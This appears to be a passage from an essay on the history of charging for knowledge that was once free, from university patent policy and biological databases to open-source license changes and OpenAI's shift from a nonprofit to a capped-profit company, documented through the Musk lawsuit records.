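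The Charter also promised to share more safety research, and that promise has had some effect. OpenAI's *Hello World* introduces a blog for safety work that would otherwise have gone unpublished. In April 2026, Altman promised to be open about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's principles change, though The Decoder noted that the same passage reserves the right to change them.

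## Charging for knowledge that had been free

Universities, database operators and software companies that begin charging for what they used to give away usually argue either that nobody will develop an invention unless somebody owns it, or that the work will stop unless users pay. They seldom claim, as AI companies do to justify secrecy, that free access would be dangerous. Outsiders can test the arguments about ownership and funding more easily than claims of danger, because they can find out whether unowned inventions came into use and whether the money ran out.

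### Harvard's rule of 1934

Harvard restricted health patents after a quarrel over the iron lung, a machine that breathes for patients whose chest muscles are paralyzed by polio. Philip Drinker, an assistant professor at its School of Public Health, developed one in university laboratories at the request of a New York gas company. He sold the patent rights to a Boston manufacturer, Warren E. Collins, which paid him a royalty of $200 to $300 on each machine, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Trial on Patent Respirator Suit Scheduled Today* (1934). In 1931 John Haven Emerson, a Cambridge inventor who made scientific apparatus for Harvard, brought out a lighter model. It was priced at $1,000, compared with $1,500 for Drinker's, according to Time's *Respirator Fight*. Collins sued Emerson for infringement.

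Harvard's leaders first put pressure on Emerson. President Lowell told him to stop making respirators, and Emerson, according to Time, roared "I will like hell!" and drove off to sell them from the back of his Buick. According to the Disability History Museum, the dean of the Medical School asked him, as a favor to the university, to hold back his advertising for two weeks. But Drinker's royalties had angered part of the medical faculty. Hoping to end the lawsuit, the Harvard Corporation, the university's governing board, posted a notice in the two schools and told their members not to profit from patents on inventions that affect health. If a patent was needed to protect the public from misuse of an invention, the Corporation would decide who should hold it and on what terms.

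In 1934 the Corporation extended this to the whole university. The Harvard Crimson reported that nobody at Harvard could take out a patent primarily concerned with therapeutics or public health without the Corporation's consent, and that Harvard itself would take out such patents only if it dedicated them to the public. The university also offered legal help to anyone who wanted to stop others from patenting a discovery. The earlier notice had restricted only professors, but the 1934 rule also kept Harvard from earning income from these patents. Harvard had concluded that the price of Drinker's machine kept the public from benefiting from it.

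Harvard was then three centuries old but had only recently begun dealing with patents. The lawsuit gave the Corporation some support. According to the law firm Harness IP (2024), a federal court held Drinker's patents invalid in 1935 because of a design published in 1876, and an appeals court restored only one of them the next year. Emerson had meanwhile begun selling a cheaper machine despite the patents. He also argued in court, as *Philip Drinker versus John Haven Emerson* recounts, that lifesaving devices should be available to every patient.

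### Patents at arm's length

Other American universities also worried about patents, but most let someone else manage theirs. *Private Parts*, Bhaven Sampat's history of academic patenting, traces the practice to Frederick Cottrell, a Berkeley chemist who invented a pollution-control device. Cottrell considered giving his patents to the public, but thought no manufacturer would invest without some protection, since "what is everybody's business is nobody's business." He also considered letting the University of California license them, but feared that if the plan made money, other universities would copy it and begin to compete and keep secrets. In 1912 he instead founded the Research Corporation, a nonprofit that licensed patents and spent the proceeds on research. MIT signed an agreement with it in 1937, and by the late 1960s it had agreements with some 200 universities.

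Harry Steenbock, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, discovered how to raise the vitamin D content of food by irradiating it, and wanted a patent to stop incompetent firms from misusing the process. The university thought the income was not worth the political and financial risk of managing the patent. Several alumni therefore set up the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation in 1924 (Ryan and Frye give 1925), a legally separate body that licensed the patent and returned part of the royalties to Steenbock and the university. This let the university receive income from the patent without being seen to run a business.

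Columbia left patenting to its professors and declared that holding patents was "not deemed within the sphere of the University's scholarly objectives." But it prohibited patents on biomedical research, as did Harvard, Yale, Chicago and Johns Hopkins. Sampat infers that these universities thought it especially wrong to restrict inventions that affect health. All five dropped their prohibitions in the 1970s.

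### Monsanto and the policy of 1975

Early in 1975 the chemical company Monsanto agreed to give Harvard Medical School up to $23 million over twelve years for molecular biology. The Harvard Crimson's *Monsanto to Give $23 Million For Medical School Research* reported that Monsanto would have the right to develop any resulting products and Harvard would control the research. Part of the money went to Judah Folkman, who was studying a substance that makes tumors attract the blood vessels they need to grow. The yearly cost was less than 2 percent of Monsanto's research budget.

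Harvard's 1934 rule dedicated health inventions to the public, which conflicted with its agreement to promise them to Monsanto. The university suspended the rule so that the agreement could go through, and a new committee wrote a policy to replace it, as Nicholas Lemann reported in *Special Deal For Monsanto*. "We had to do a lot of soul searching," the university's treasurer said. The Corporation adopted the new policy on 3 November 1975. Harvard University's *Statement of Policy in Regard to Intellectual Property* (1975), in its present, amended form, gives the purpose as "to codify existing practices" and replace the 1934 rule. The best known of those practices, the Monsanto agreement, was less than a year old when the Corporation adopted the policy.

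Lemann, writing for the student newspaper, thought the old policy was noble but unproductive. He wrote that professors cared more about research than about getting products to market, and that companies would not distribute an invention without a patent to protect them. He gave no example of a Harvard discovery that had gone unused for this reason.

Under the 1934 rule, anyone could see whether Harvard had dedicated a health patent to the public. Under the present policy, public benefit comes before financial gain, but it is also "appropriate and often desirable" for the university and its inventors to make money. One office has sole discretion over how to commercialize an invention, so long as it takes the public interest into account. An outsider would find it very hard to show that the office had broken this policy.

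Seven years into the agreement, Folkman said he had felt "no pressure at all" to do research that would pay off for Monsanto, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Corporate Ties*. Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University professor, was troubled that Harvard had published only a summary of the contract. A Medical School official replied that an institution's private papers were its own. Outsiders therefore could not read the full contract to see what Harvard had granted in return for the money.

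### The company Harvard did not start

In 1980 Harvard considered going into business with one of its professors, the molecular biologist Mark Ptashne, who wanted to found a genetic engineering company. His laboratory had developed a gene-splicing technique for making interferon, a protein with possible medical uses, and Time's *Research vs. profit at Harvard* reported that sales of such products might eventually bring in millions. Harvard would license its patents on his work and lend its name to the search for investors. In return it would get a minority of the shares and some royalties without investing any money.

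The Harvard Crimson's *The Ptashne Fiasco* gives the fullest account of what followed. The university's lawyer introduced the plan to the faculty in a nine-page memo, "Technology Transfer at Harvard University," which did not name Ptashne. People asked whether Harvard could treat a professor normally if he was also its business partner, and how it would choose between two professors' rival proposals. Otto Solbrig, a biologist on the faculty's council, said the administrators "saw dollar signs and got excited."

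Derek Bok, Harvard's president, dropped the plan that November but said the obstacles were surmountable. The Harvard Crimson's *Of Professors and Money* (1980) reported that he also left open a similar venture in which Harvard would take a share of profits but own no stock. The newspaper's student editors thought opposition from the faculty, the press and other universities had left him no choice. In his next annual report, excerpted in The Harvard Crimson's *Bok on the Record*, Bok warned that money might influence which problems professors chose, draw them away from research and teaching, introduce secrecy, and weaken leadership and morale in science. He still favored patent licensing, consulting and joint projects with companies, as Paul Barrett reported in *The University's Role*. Ptashne founded his company without Harvard and soon asked to rent laboratory space in a Harvard-affiliated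 hospital, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Ptashne DNA Firm Requests Lab Space*.

Solbrig, who had opposed the company, approved of the Monsanto contract, which he said had "zero strings attached." These positions are consistent if the main concern is the university's internal life. Ptashne's company threatened to bring favoritism and divided loyalties into the faculty, while Monsanto's exclusive rights could harm people outside it, including patients, through higher prices, and competing manufacturers. The 1934 rule had protected both groups. Yet The Scientist's *Did Harvard Abandon 'Ethic' for Dollars?* credits the Ptashne decision with earning Harvard its reputation as a "bastion of purity," although Harvard had given up the 1934 rule five years before that decision.

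### The claim that an unpatented invention dies

Lemann's argument was already old. In 1920 the engineer Elihu Thomson told MIT graduates, "Publish an invention freely, and it will almost surely die," in a speech that Archie Palmer quoted in *Patents and University Research*. The argument is that turning a laboratory result into a product costs money, and if anyone may copy the product, the first company bears the cost and its rivals share the gain. Each company therefore waits for another to go first. The argument is strongest for drugs, which are slow and expensive to test and cheap to copy.

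The best American evidence also came from drugs. Pharmaceutical companies used to test compounds that university chemists made with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In 1962 the NIH's parent department, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, began requiring the companies to sign agreements that limited their patent rights, and they stopped testing. Two reports in 1968 attributed this to the policy. But Steve Sturdy (2025) notes in *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* that the NIH's patent counsel later described the companies' behavior toward its patents as "a virtual boycott." The companies may have stopped because testing no longer made business sense, or because they wanted better terms.

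When Congress considered letting universities keep patents on federally funded research, witnesses relied on two sets of figures. A 1976 report had found that the government had licensed fewer than 5 percent of the 28,000 patents it owned. A 1968 report by the consulting firm Harbridge House had found that inventions came into use more often when contractors held the patents. Sampat, drawing on the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg, explains that these figures did not support the witnesses' conclusion because most of the patents (63 percent in the 1976 report and 83 percent in the Harbridge House sample) came from research for the Defense Department. The department readily let contractors keep any patent they wanted, so the government was left with the ones they did not want. Most of the patents also came from companies rather than universities, and Harbridge House had said that its own data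 were inconclusive.

Two of the most profitable university patents count against the argument that industry needs patents to adopt university inventions. Stanford and the University of California patented the basic method of recombinant DNA, which Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had announced in 1974. Companies were using it before the universities began licensing it, and the Stanford manager who ran the program later said that such licensing was "really a tax." Columbia, which had once considered patents foreign to its scholarly purposes, patented Richard Axel's method for inserting genes into cells after firms had already adopted it from the scientific literature, and threatened to sue those that did not buy a license. *Is Bayh-Dole Good for Developing Countries?* puts the royalties at $255 million for recombinant DNA and $790 million for Axel's method.

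Sampat concludes only that some inventions need a patent before anyone will develop them, that nobody knows how many, and that universities may also patent the others. Writing in the early 2000s, he also found no systematic evidence that patenting had damaged open science.

### How patenting spread

The Bayh-Dole Act, which President Carter signed a few weeks after Bok dropped the Ptashne plan, let universities, other nonprofits and small businesses keep the patents on federally funded inventions. University patenting grew almost as fast in the twelve years before the Act as in the twelve after it, though many people credit or blame the Act for all of it. Elizabeth Popp Berman (2008) points out in *Why Did Universities Start Patenting?* that universities received about 100 patents in 1968, 350 in 1980 and 1,400 in 1992.

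Berman, a sociologist, attributes the earlier growth to a few officials. Norman Latker, whom the NIH hired in 1963 as its first patent counsel, believed the government managed inventions badly. After the embarrassing reports of 1968, he revived a contract called an Institutional Patent Agreement. A university that signed one could keep the patents on all inventions from the department's grants that met certain conditions, instead of applying for each one separately. The National Science Foundation (NSF) adopted the same contract in 1973. These agreements and a similar arrangement at the Defense Department could by then cover almost 80 percent of federal research money at universities.

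They also required each university to put one person in charge of inventions. In 1974 these new administrators formed a professional association and began teaching one another how to patent and license. When the health department, worried about medical costs, began to reconsider its generosity in 1977, universities had employees whose jobs depended on patents and who could lobby for a law. Latker and his allies left large companies out of the bill, which weakened the complaint that it gave public property to big business. They presented the bill as a response to Japanese competition, and the Senate passed it 91 to 4.

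Berman estimates that Latker's change of policy produced 30 to 35 extra patents a year by the early 1970s, about a quarter to a third of the increase in that period. Other causes, such as growth in biomedical research and tighter university budgets, account for much of the increase. The agreements did help Harvard. Latker (1978), in *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Steven Atkinson*, suggested to Harvard's patent committee that the Monsanto contract might serve as an example of private money that Harvard's agreement with the department had made possible.

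According to Sampat, no witness at the hearings discussed what patenting might do to the norms of academic science. Congress was debating productivity when it settled a matter that had troubled Cottrell and the Harvard Corporation. Sampat thinks one of the Act's most important effects on universities was to make patenting respectable, so that royalties, once an embarrassment, became a sign of enterprise. Few universities made much money from patents. In 1998 a tenth of the research universities earned over 60 percent of the licensing revenue, and Sampat thinks most universities were probably losing money on patents.

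Grischa Metlay argued in *Reconsidering Renormalization* (2006) that this history was less of a break than critics suggest when, as they often do, they describe it as commercial norms replacing Merton's. The debates of the 1930s support Metlay's view, because scientists were already defending patents in much the same terms as they did later. In January 1934, the same year that Harvard restricted patents, a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science listed nine common objections to academic patents, which Palmer reprints. They include secrecy and distraction from research, two of the four dangers that Bok described in 1981. The committee rejected the objections, arguing that patent income was no more tainted than textbook royalties and noting that the Depression had cut research funds.

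The arguments therefore changed little, though the institutions acting on them changed a great deal. In 1934 a university that wanted patent income usually went through an outside body and worried about its reputation. Fifty years later it had its own office to earn that income. Eisenberg and Cook-Deegan write that universities' conduct over patents is now hard to explain except as a pursuit of revenue. Cottrell had predicted this when he decided not to give his patents to the University of California.

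### Databases without grants

Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins whose entries experts check and annotate by hand, began charging because its grants had nearly ended. Amos Bairoch created it as a doctoral student in Geneva and released it in July 1986 with nearly 4,000 entries, according to the obituary *Amos Bairoch (1957–2025)*. Ten years later it had around 100,000 users and almost closed. The Swiss science foundation funded specific projects for limited periods, not continuing services, the staff explained on their website, Expasy. The Swiss government would pay if the European Union approved a new proposal. The EU's reviewers rejected it, apparently because they thought it asked only for new developments, yet they approved other projects that depended on Swiss-Prot.

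The Swiss-Prot group had two months to find money. More than 2,500 messages of support arrived, and interim funding kept the database running for two more years, as *Bioinformatics on a national scale* recounts. From September 1998 companies had to pay an annual subscription, while academic users still paid nothing. The group justified the fee by arguing that "no major life sciences research lab can function without" such a database, yet its survival was in doubt. Bairoch told *Science* that the budget of $3 million a year was half of what the work needed (Williams and Stone 1998, *User fee for protein database*). At least five biological databases had recently begun charging companies when *Financing a future for public biological data* appeared.

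In 2002 the NIH called for proposals to fund such a resource. The Swiss group joined its European partner and an American one in a consortium called UniProt. The staff had said they were charging companies because public funding had failed, and with the new money they made Swiss-Prot free to companies again. In February 2003 a mailing-list post, *EMBOSS+SwissProt+Prosite on public server, problem ???*, still discussed how to keep unlicensed commercial users away from a public copy. By 2017 about 500,000 people a month used UniProt at no charge, according to SIB (2017), the Swiss institute that helps run it.

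The Arabidopsis Information Resource, or TAIR, had no such rescue. It collects what biologists know about the genes of thale cress, a small plant widely used in basic research. The NSF supported it from 1999, then reduced its grants and ended them. In 2013 the staff moved it to a new nonprofit, Phoenix Bioinformatics, and began selling subscriptions, first to companies and then to universities and other institutions. TAIR charged academic users, which Swiss-Prot never did. Visitors can still read a limited number of pages without paying, and Phoenix releases the data to everyone after a year. Subscribers pay mainly for the newest entries and convenient access, and laboratories that can't afford a subscription get the same information late.

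### Software licenses and rival copies

Elastic and Redis built their businesses on open-source software, which anyone may use, change and sell. They earned money from extra features, support and hosting. Amazon and other cloud companies hosted the same software for their own customers and, in Elastic's and Redis's view, took the revenue without contributing enough in return.

In 2018 Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, promised never to change the license on its existing open-source code. In January 2021 it announced that it would release new versions under a choice of two restrictive licenses, and blamed Amazon by name. One license forbids selling the software as a hosted service, and the other allows it only if the seller publishes the code of the entire service. The Open Source Initiative, which certifies open-source licenses, has approved neither. But Elastic could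 not withdraw permission for versions it had already released, so Amazon copied the last open version and developed it as a separate product, OpenSearch.

In August 2024 Elastic added a third license option, the AGPL, a recognized open-source license that requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to share the modifications. Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, said the earlier license change had worked, because Amazon was now committed to its own copy and customers no longer confused the two.

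Redis, whose database keeps data in a computer's memory for speed, did much the same but faster. In 2018 the company said its software's core would keep its permissive license, but in March 2024 it replaced that license with restrictive ones. About a week later the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, announced a copy called Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Redis added the AGPL as a license option in May 2025, and its chief executive admitted that the 2024 license change had hurt relations with the software's community.

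Both returns were partial, because the AGPL places more conditions on users than the original licenses did. The companies went back once their largest competitors had copies of their own. By then the restrictive licenses had less revenue left to protect and were still losing them goodwill, though their complaints about the cloud providers had not proved false. An open-source license is a strong founding commitment in one respect, because an organization that drops it cannot stop others from continuing under the old terms and so gains less by leaving. Swiss-Prot's commercial users could not continue the database's new entries themselves, since only its staff were writing them.

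The companies that defended openness here were among the richest in the world, and they had their own reasons. Sturdy describes a similar case with genes. In 1991 Craig Venter, then a biologist at the NIH, found a quick way to identify genes from short fragments of DNA and applied for patents on 337 of the fragments. He applied for another 2,375 the next year, and by 1994 two new companies had together applied for tens of thousands. Other private companies then worked to keep such sequences unpatented. Sturdy argues that they wanted to protect their influence over drug development and were not acting from public spirit.

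### What closing costs research

Venter later led Celera, a company that raced the public Human Genome Project to sequence the human genome. The public project put its results online for anyone to use. Celera let academics use its data for noncommercial research, but companies had to negotiate a license for commercial use. These terms applied to each gene only until the public project sequenced it, at most two years later. The economist Heidi Williams used the contest to measure the effect of the restrictions.

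Williams's *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013) compared the roughly 1,700 genes that only Celera had sequenced in 2001 with those already in the public domain. She counted later scientific papers linking each gene to a trait or disease, and checked whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test based on it. Because the public project might have sequenced the most interesting genes first, she also compared genes sequenced in the same year, and followed Celera's genes before and after they became free. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent, and the genes still lagged in both years after the restrictions ended.

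The finding is relevant to databases such as Swiss-Prot because Celera also left academics largely free to use its data and charged companies. Such terms can still slow academic work, since researchers who hope to turn a result into a product have reason to prefer genes without conditions. Other kinds of ownership may not have this effect. Sampat and Williams (2019) compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that patents had, on average, no important effect on later research. The difference may arise because a patent makes the sequence public, while Celera's contracts restricted the use of the data themselves.

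Harvard patented the OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered to develop cancer readily, and licensed it exclusively to DuPont, a large backer of the laboratory that had created it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Patent Pending* (2016), DuPont sold the mouse at about five times the price of other laboratory mice. It also demanded "reach-through rights," a share of revenue from inventions that buyers made using the mouse. *The mouse that trolled* recounts that in 2010 the Jackson Laboratory, a nonprofit that distributes mice to researchers, asked the NIH for help because a patent holder wanted it to stop distributing 22 strains used in Alzheimer's research.

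In 1998 and 1999 the NIH persuaded DuPont to relax its terms for academic scientists using the OncoMouse or mice made with a gene-editing tool called Cre-lox. In *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), Fiona Murray and colleagues tracked citations to the papers that first described various engineered mice. They compared mice covered by the agreements with similar mice that were not, before and after the change. Research on the covered mice increased significantly relative to the others. Much of the increase came from scientists and institutions that had not worked with those mice before, and the research spread into new topics.

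The study begins after the mice existed, so it cannot show whether anyone would have created them without the prospect of a patent. It does identify a harm that Harvard and DuPont could not have seen in their royalty accounts, because the researchers whom the terms deterred never became customers.

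## How OpenAI's leaders argued for a for-profit company

Swiss-Prot's staff began charging companies when their grants had nearly run out, but OpenAI's leaders gave up a purely nonprofit structure because of costs they expected years later. They thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would cost more to build than donors would ever give. They made this argument in emails, text messages and private notes before making it in public. Both sides in Elon Musk's lawsuit have published the passages that help their case, so the record is unusually full but far from neutral.

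### The promise of 2015

Sam Altman's first proposal to Musk, in May 2015, already combined a charity with private reward. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he suggested that the technology should belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit" while the people building it got "startup-like compensation if it works." A month later he proposed paying researchers partly in shares of Y Combinator, the startup investor he ran, so their gains would not depend on what they built.

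On 20 November Musk wrote that this structure "doesn't seem optimal," because a nonprofit salary combined with Y Combinator stock would muddy people's incentives. He thought it "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit," a C corp being an ordinary American company with shareholders. A timeline by OpenAI (2024) opens with this email as evidence that Musk questioned the nonprofit from the start. He did question it, but he objected to how OpenAI would pay its staff and did not mention the cost of research.

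Musk went along with the nonprofit anyway. Two days later he urged the founders to announce far more than the $100 million they had in mind, to avoid "sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He suggested $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others did not give. The announcement reported commitments of $1 billion. In a court motion, OpenAI (2025) said it received about $133.2 million in donations from 2016 to 2020, or 13 percent of the announced amount. Musk gave about $38 million.

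The founders used the nonprofit form to recruit. In his draft of the announcement, Musk described a company "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns." He admitted that the pay was low and hoped that the goal and the structure would matter most to the best people in the field. On the day of the announcement, Altman heard that Google's DeepMind was about to make his recruits large counteroffers. He told Musk that the recruits felt DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. OpenAI still raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000 the next day.

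OpenAI promised less in its legal text than in its announcement. OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation of a Non-Stock Corporation* (2015), filed on 8 December, set up a nonprofit for charitable or educational purposes, to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The corporation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable," which left the directors a good deal of discretion. None of these clauses barred the nonprofit from owning a company. In 2020 OpenAI amended the certificate, changing the nonprofit's purpose to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and replacing "open source" with "distribute."

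When OpenAI applied for tax exemption, it reported no plans for joint ventures with for-profit entities and wrote that it "does not plan to play any role in developing commercial products," according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. An organization may change its plans, so this was a weaker commitment than a prohibition, but it came closer than the certificate to ruling out what OpenAI later did.

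### The argument from computing cost

In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, thought that AI progress was limited by ideas. He told Musk that top people produce the powerful ideas and that large clusters of computers "play a less important role." By June 2017 he had changed his mind. He explained that a big cluster used to help a laboratory run many experiments at once, which was of limited value, so a university could keep up with Google. Researchers had since learned to run a single experiment on hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train neural networks, and could complete one 100 times larger in about the same time. As a result, he argued, a laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger to compete.

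OpenAI had run into the problem in its own work on the video game Dota 2. Each experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, even though the researchers were attempting only the simple version, with one player on each side.

On 12 July Sutskever sent Musk and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, an email headed "The business of building AGI." He argued that breakthroughs usually come from models that take seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of longer experiments and use a bigger model if training takes less time. He concluded that the available hardware limits what anyone can discover. He wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible and estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, had about 100,000. Spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year, but he believed AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B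 in hardware."

A charity could have afforded the first step. The 5,000 GPUs would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. Only the forecast $10 billion required investors. In the same email, Sutskever also predicted convincing chatbots and consistent victories in programming competitions within three years, but both came later. He expected researchers to have "completely solved" robotics by 2020, which they had not. He was right that OpenAI would need much more money, but his figure was too low, since OpenAI has raised tens of billions of dollars.

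The argument also depends on OpenAI having to be among the first to build AGI. Sutskever's list of requirements began with having the best AI results each year. A nonprofit that studied safety or advised governments would not need $10 billion. Altman defended the assumption in the draft of the OpenAI Charter that he sent Musk in April 2018, which stated that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient" to influence how AGI affects society. But under the same draft, OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI. The need to lead the field was therefore a judgement about how to serve the mission, and someone who disagreed could accept all of Sutskever's figures and still see no need for a company.

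### Agreement on a company, and the break with Musk

The founders agreed on a for-profit company within weeks. On 13 July Brockman told Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, calling it "maybe another reason to change course." Brockman replied with a schedule in which OpenAI would remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, turn into a for-profit maker of AI and hardware in 2018, and later become a government project. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best Dota players one on one, and Musk wrote that this was "the triggering event" for the next step.

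They then quarreled over who would own and control the company. In late August Zilis reported to Musk that Brockman and Sutskever could accept Musk having nearly full control for two or three years if he gave the company enough of his time. They wanted an "ironclad" agreement that no one person would control AGI after that. They also wanted larger stakes for themselves and the staff, and they wanted to raise between $200 million and $1 billion at the outset. Musk found this "very annoying."

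According to messages between Zilis and Brockman, Musk was insisting on 50 to 60 percent of the shares by early September. He wrote on 13 September that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company," but that this would change quickly as the board grew, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence. Two days later his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The founders usually called this a "B-corp."

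On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." They reminded him that he had helped start OpenAI partly because he feared that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship." In the same email they told Altman that they did not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also blamed themselves for not objecting sooner, saying they had let "the idea of financial return" drive their decisions. Musk answered nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup."

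Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and two days later Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with it. They believed a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman was confident only of tens of millions. He said that Holden Karnofsky, who directed grants at Open Philanthropy, disliked the move to a for-profit and might give more, perhaps $100 million, if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. So in the autumn of 2017 the founders did not yet know how much they could raise as a charity.

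Musk next proposed moving OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work there, argued for the move in January 2018. He thought OpenAI could not match Google's spending, and that publishing everything without being able to compete might only help Google "for free." He said a for-profit conversion would bring in investment, but warned that building a product would "steal focus from AI research" and that investors might push the company in the wrong directions. He preferred to use Tesla as a "cash cow." When the founders had earlier discussed buying a chip company through Tesla, Brockman and Sutskever objected that Tesla's duty to maximize shareholders' returns did not fit OpenAI's mission. Musk left the board in February 2018.

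### Brockman's private notes

Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private notes for the lawsuit. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports the most quoted line, which Brockman wrote in late summer 2017 while considering Musk's terms: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He added that accepting the terms would "nuke" both the founders' ability to choose and "the economics." In May 2026 he testified that he had been at "a fork in the road," according to Sherwood News, deciding whether to cede control to Musk or raise capital without him. By then his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The note is better evidence than the stake's value of what he wanted when he made the decision.

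The entry for 6 November 2017 is harder to interpret. Musk's court filing quoted Brockman as concluding that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp" and saying that they could not claim to be committed to the nonprofit: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, told Bloomberg that OpenAI's leaders had made "knowingly false assurances" to enrich themselves (*OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*).

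OpenAI replied by publishing longer excerpts. *The truth Elon left out* (2026) says that Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for some time and agreeing not to recruit one another's staff. They never accepted. On this reading, Brockman was warning himself against a promise he might break. The next lines of the entry support OpenAI's reading, because he drafts a more careful statement saying that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. He also ranked a well-funded nonprofit second among their options, behind a B-corp with suitable controls and ahead of quitting.

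The longer text explains another passage less well. Brockman expected that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit without him. OpenAI maintains that he and Sutskever had shared their preference with Musk and his staff, which is hard to reconcile with the word "correctly." Brockman also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out," although Sutskever felt that removing Musk would be wrong and they did not remove him. The following January Brockman told Musk that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit" to keep the moral high ground. In the same email he said that possible backers had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments.

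If Brockman misled Musk, the deception was brief. In March 2018 Zilis told Musk that Altman was planning to take money from large companies in return for a limited profit. A year later Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement, and Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the new company. Musk sued in 2024. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that a jury found in 2026 that he had waited too long, so the verdict did not depend on anyone's motives.

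Musk's position in 2017 weakens his claim that a for-profit company was itself a betrayal. His filing quoted him from a September call that year as wanting OpenAI to stay "essentially" philanthropic. But in OpenAI's fuller notes of the call, he asks how to "transition from non-profit" to a philanthropic B-corp or C-corp, and adds that the nonprofit should still exist in some form. He also told the others that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground." So the founders were preparing their public justification before they had settled on a structure.

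The record supports both cost and personal gain as motives. Sutskever made the cost argument in an email to colleagues before the quarrel began, and Musk and Karpathy later argued for more spending than he had requested. Brockman's notes and the joint email of 20 September show that personal gain also mattered. Altman's motives are less clear. In the November notes he describes his views on structure as "weakly held" and offers to pursue a B-corp if Brockman and Sutskever would be unhappy in a nonprofit. This suggests that he cared more about keeping them than about the legal form. In 2022 he told Musk that he had never held equity in the company.

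These documents don't show whether the founders would have created a company if it could not have made them rich. They might have made this clear by first trying hard to raise large donations. Brockman estimated that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and wrote that more money "wouldn't make us move faster" at that point. OpenAI did try to raise donations for some months, but it was also looking for other sources of capital, and investors were more interested than donors.

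### The capped-profit company of 2019

OpenAI first considered an initial coin offering, the sale of digital tokens to the public. Its safety researchers worried about the consequences, and Musk, who OpenAI says had at first supported the idea, decided that OpenAI would lose its credibility. By March 2018 Altman was planning instead to let four or five large companies invest for a return of at most 50 times their money. The draft announcement he sent Musk a year later set the limit for the first investors at 100 times, though OpenAI expected lower limits in later rounds.

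The new company, OpenAI LP, could pay investors and employees from its profits up to a cap fixed in advance for each of them. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Suppose a first-round investor put in $10 million and its share of the profits eventually came to $3 billion. The investor would keep $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. If its share came to $900 million, the investor would keep all of it, as in an ordinary company. The cap therefore protected the public only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. With any lesser success, the founders and staff could take cash, whereas a nonprofit in Glaeser and Shleifer's model can give them only perks.

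In the meantime, the nonprofit board's control of the company was supposed to protect the mission. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including payouts. Altman later told Musk that the board could also "cancel all equity if needed for safety."

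In the draft, OpenAI said it had been unable to raise enough money as a nonprofit and had considered becoming an ordinary for-profit, but feared this "would mean giving up our mission." It planned to focus on research and leave commercial products aside. Altman assured Musk that the investors knew they "should never expect a profit." In the same message, he said he was discussing an investment of several billion dollars, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI began selling access to its language models the next year. In October 2022, when investors valued it at about $20 billion, Musk called the change "a bait and switch." Altman agreed that it felt bad but replied that OpenAI had seen no other way to raise the capital and still "give the AGI to humanity."

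### The board dismisses Altman and takes him back

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board used its power over the company to dismiss Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board." More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, also signed it. Altman returned within five days, and three of those four directors left the board.

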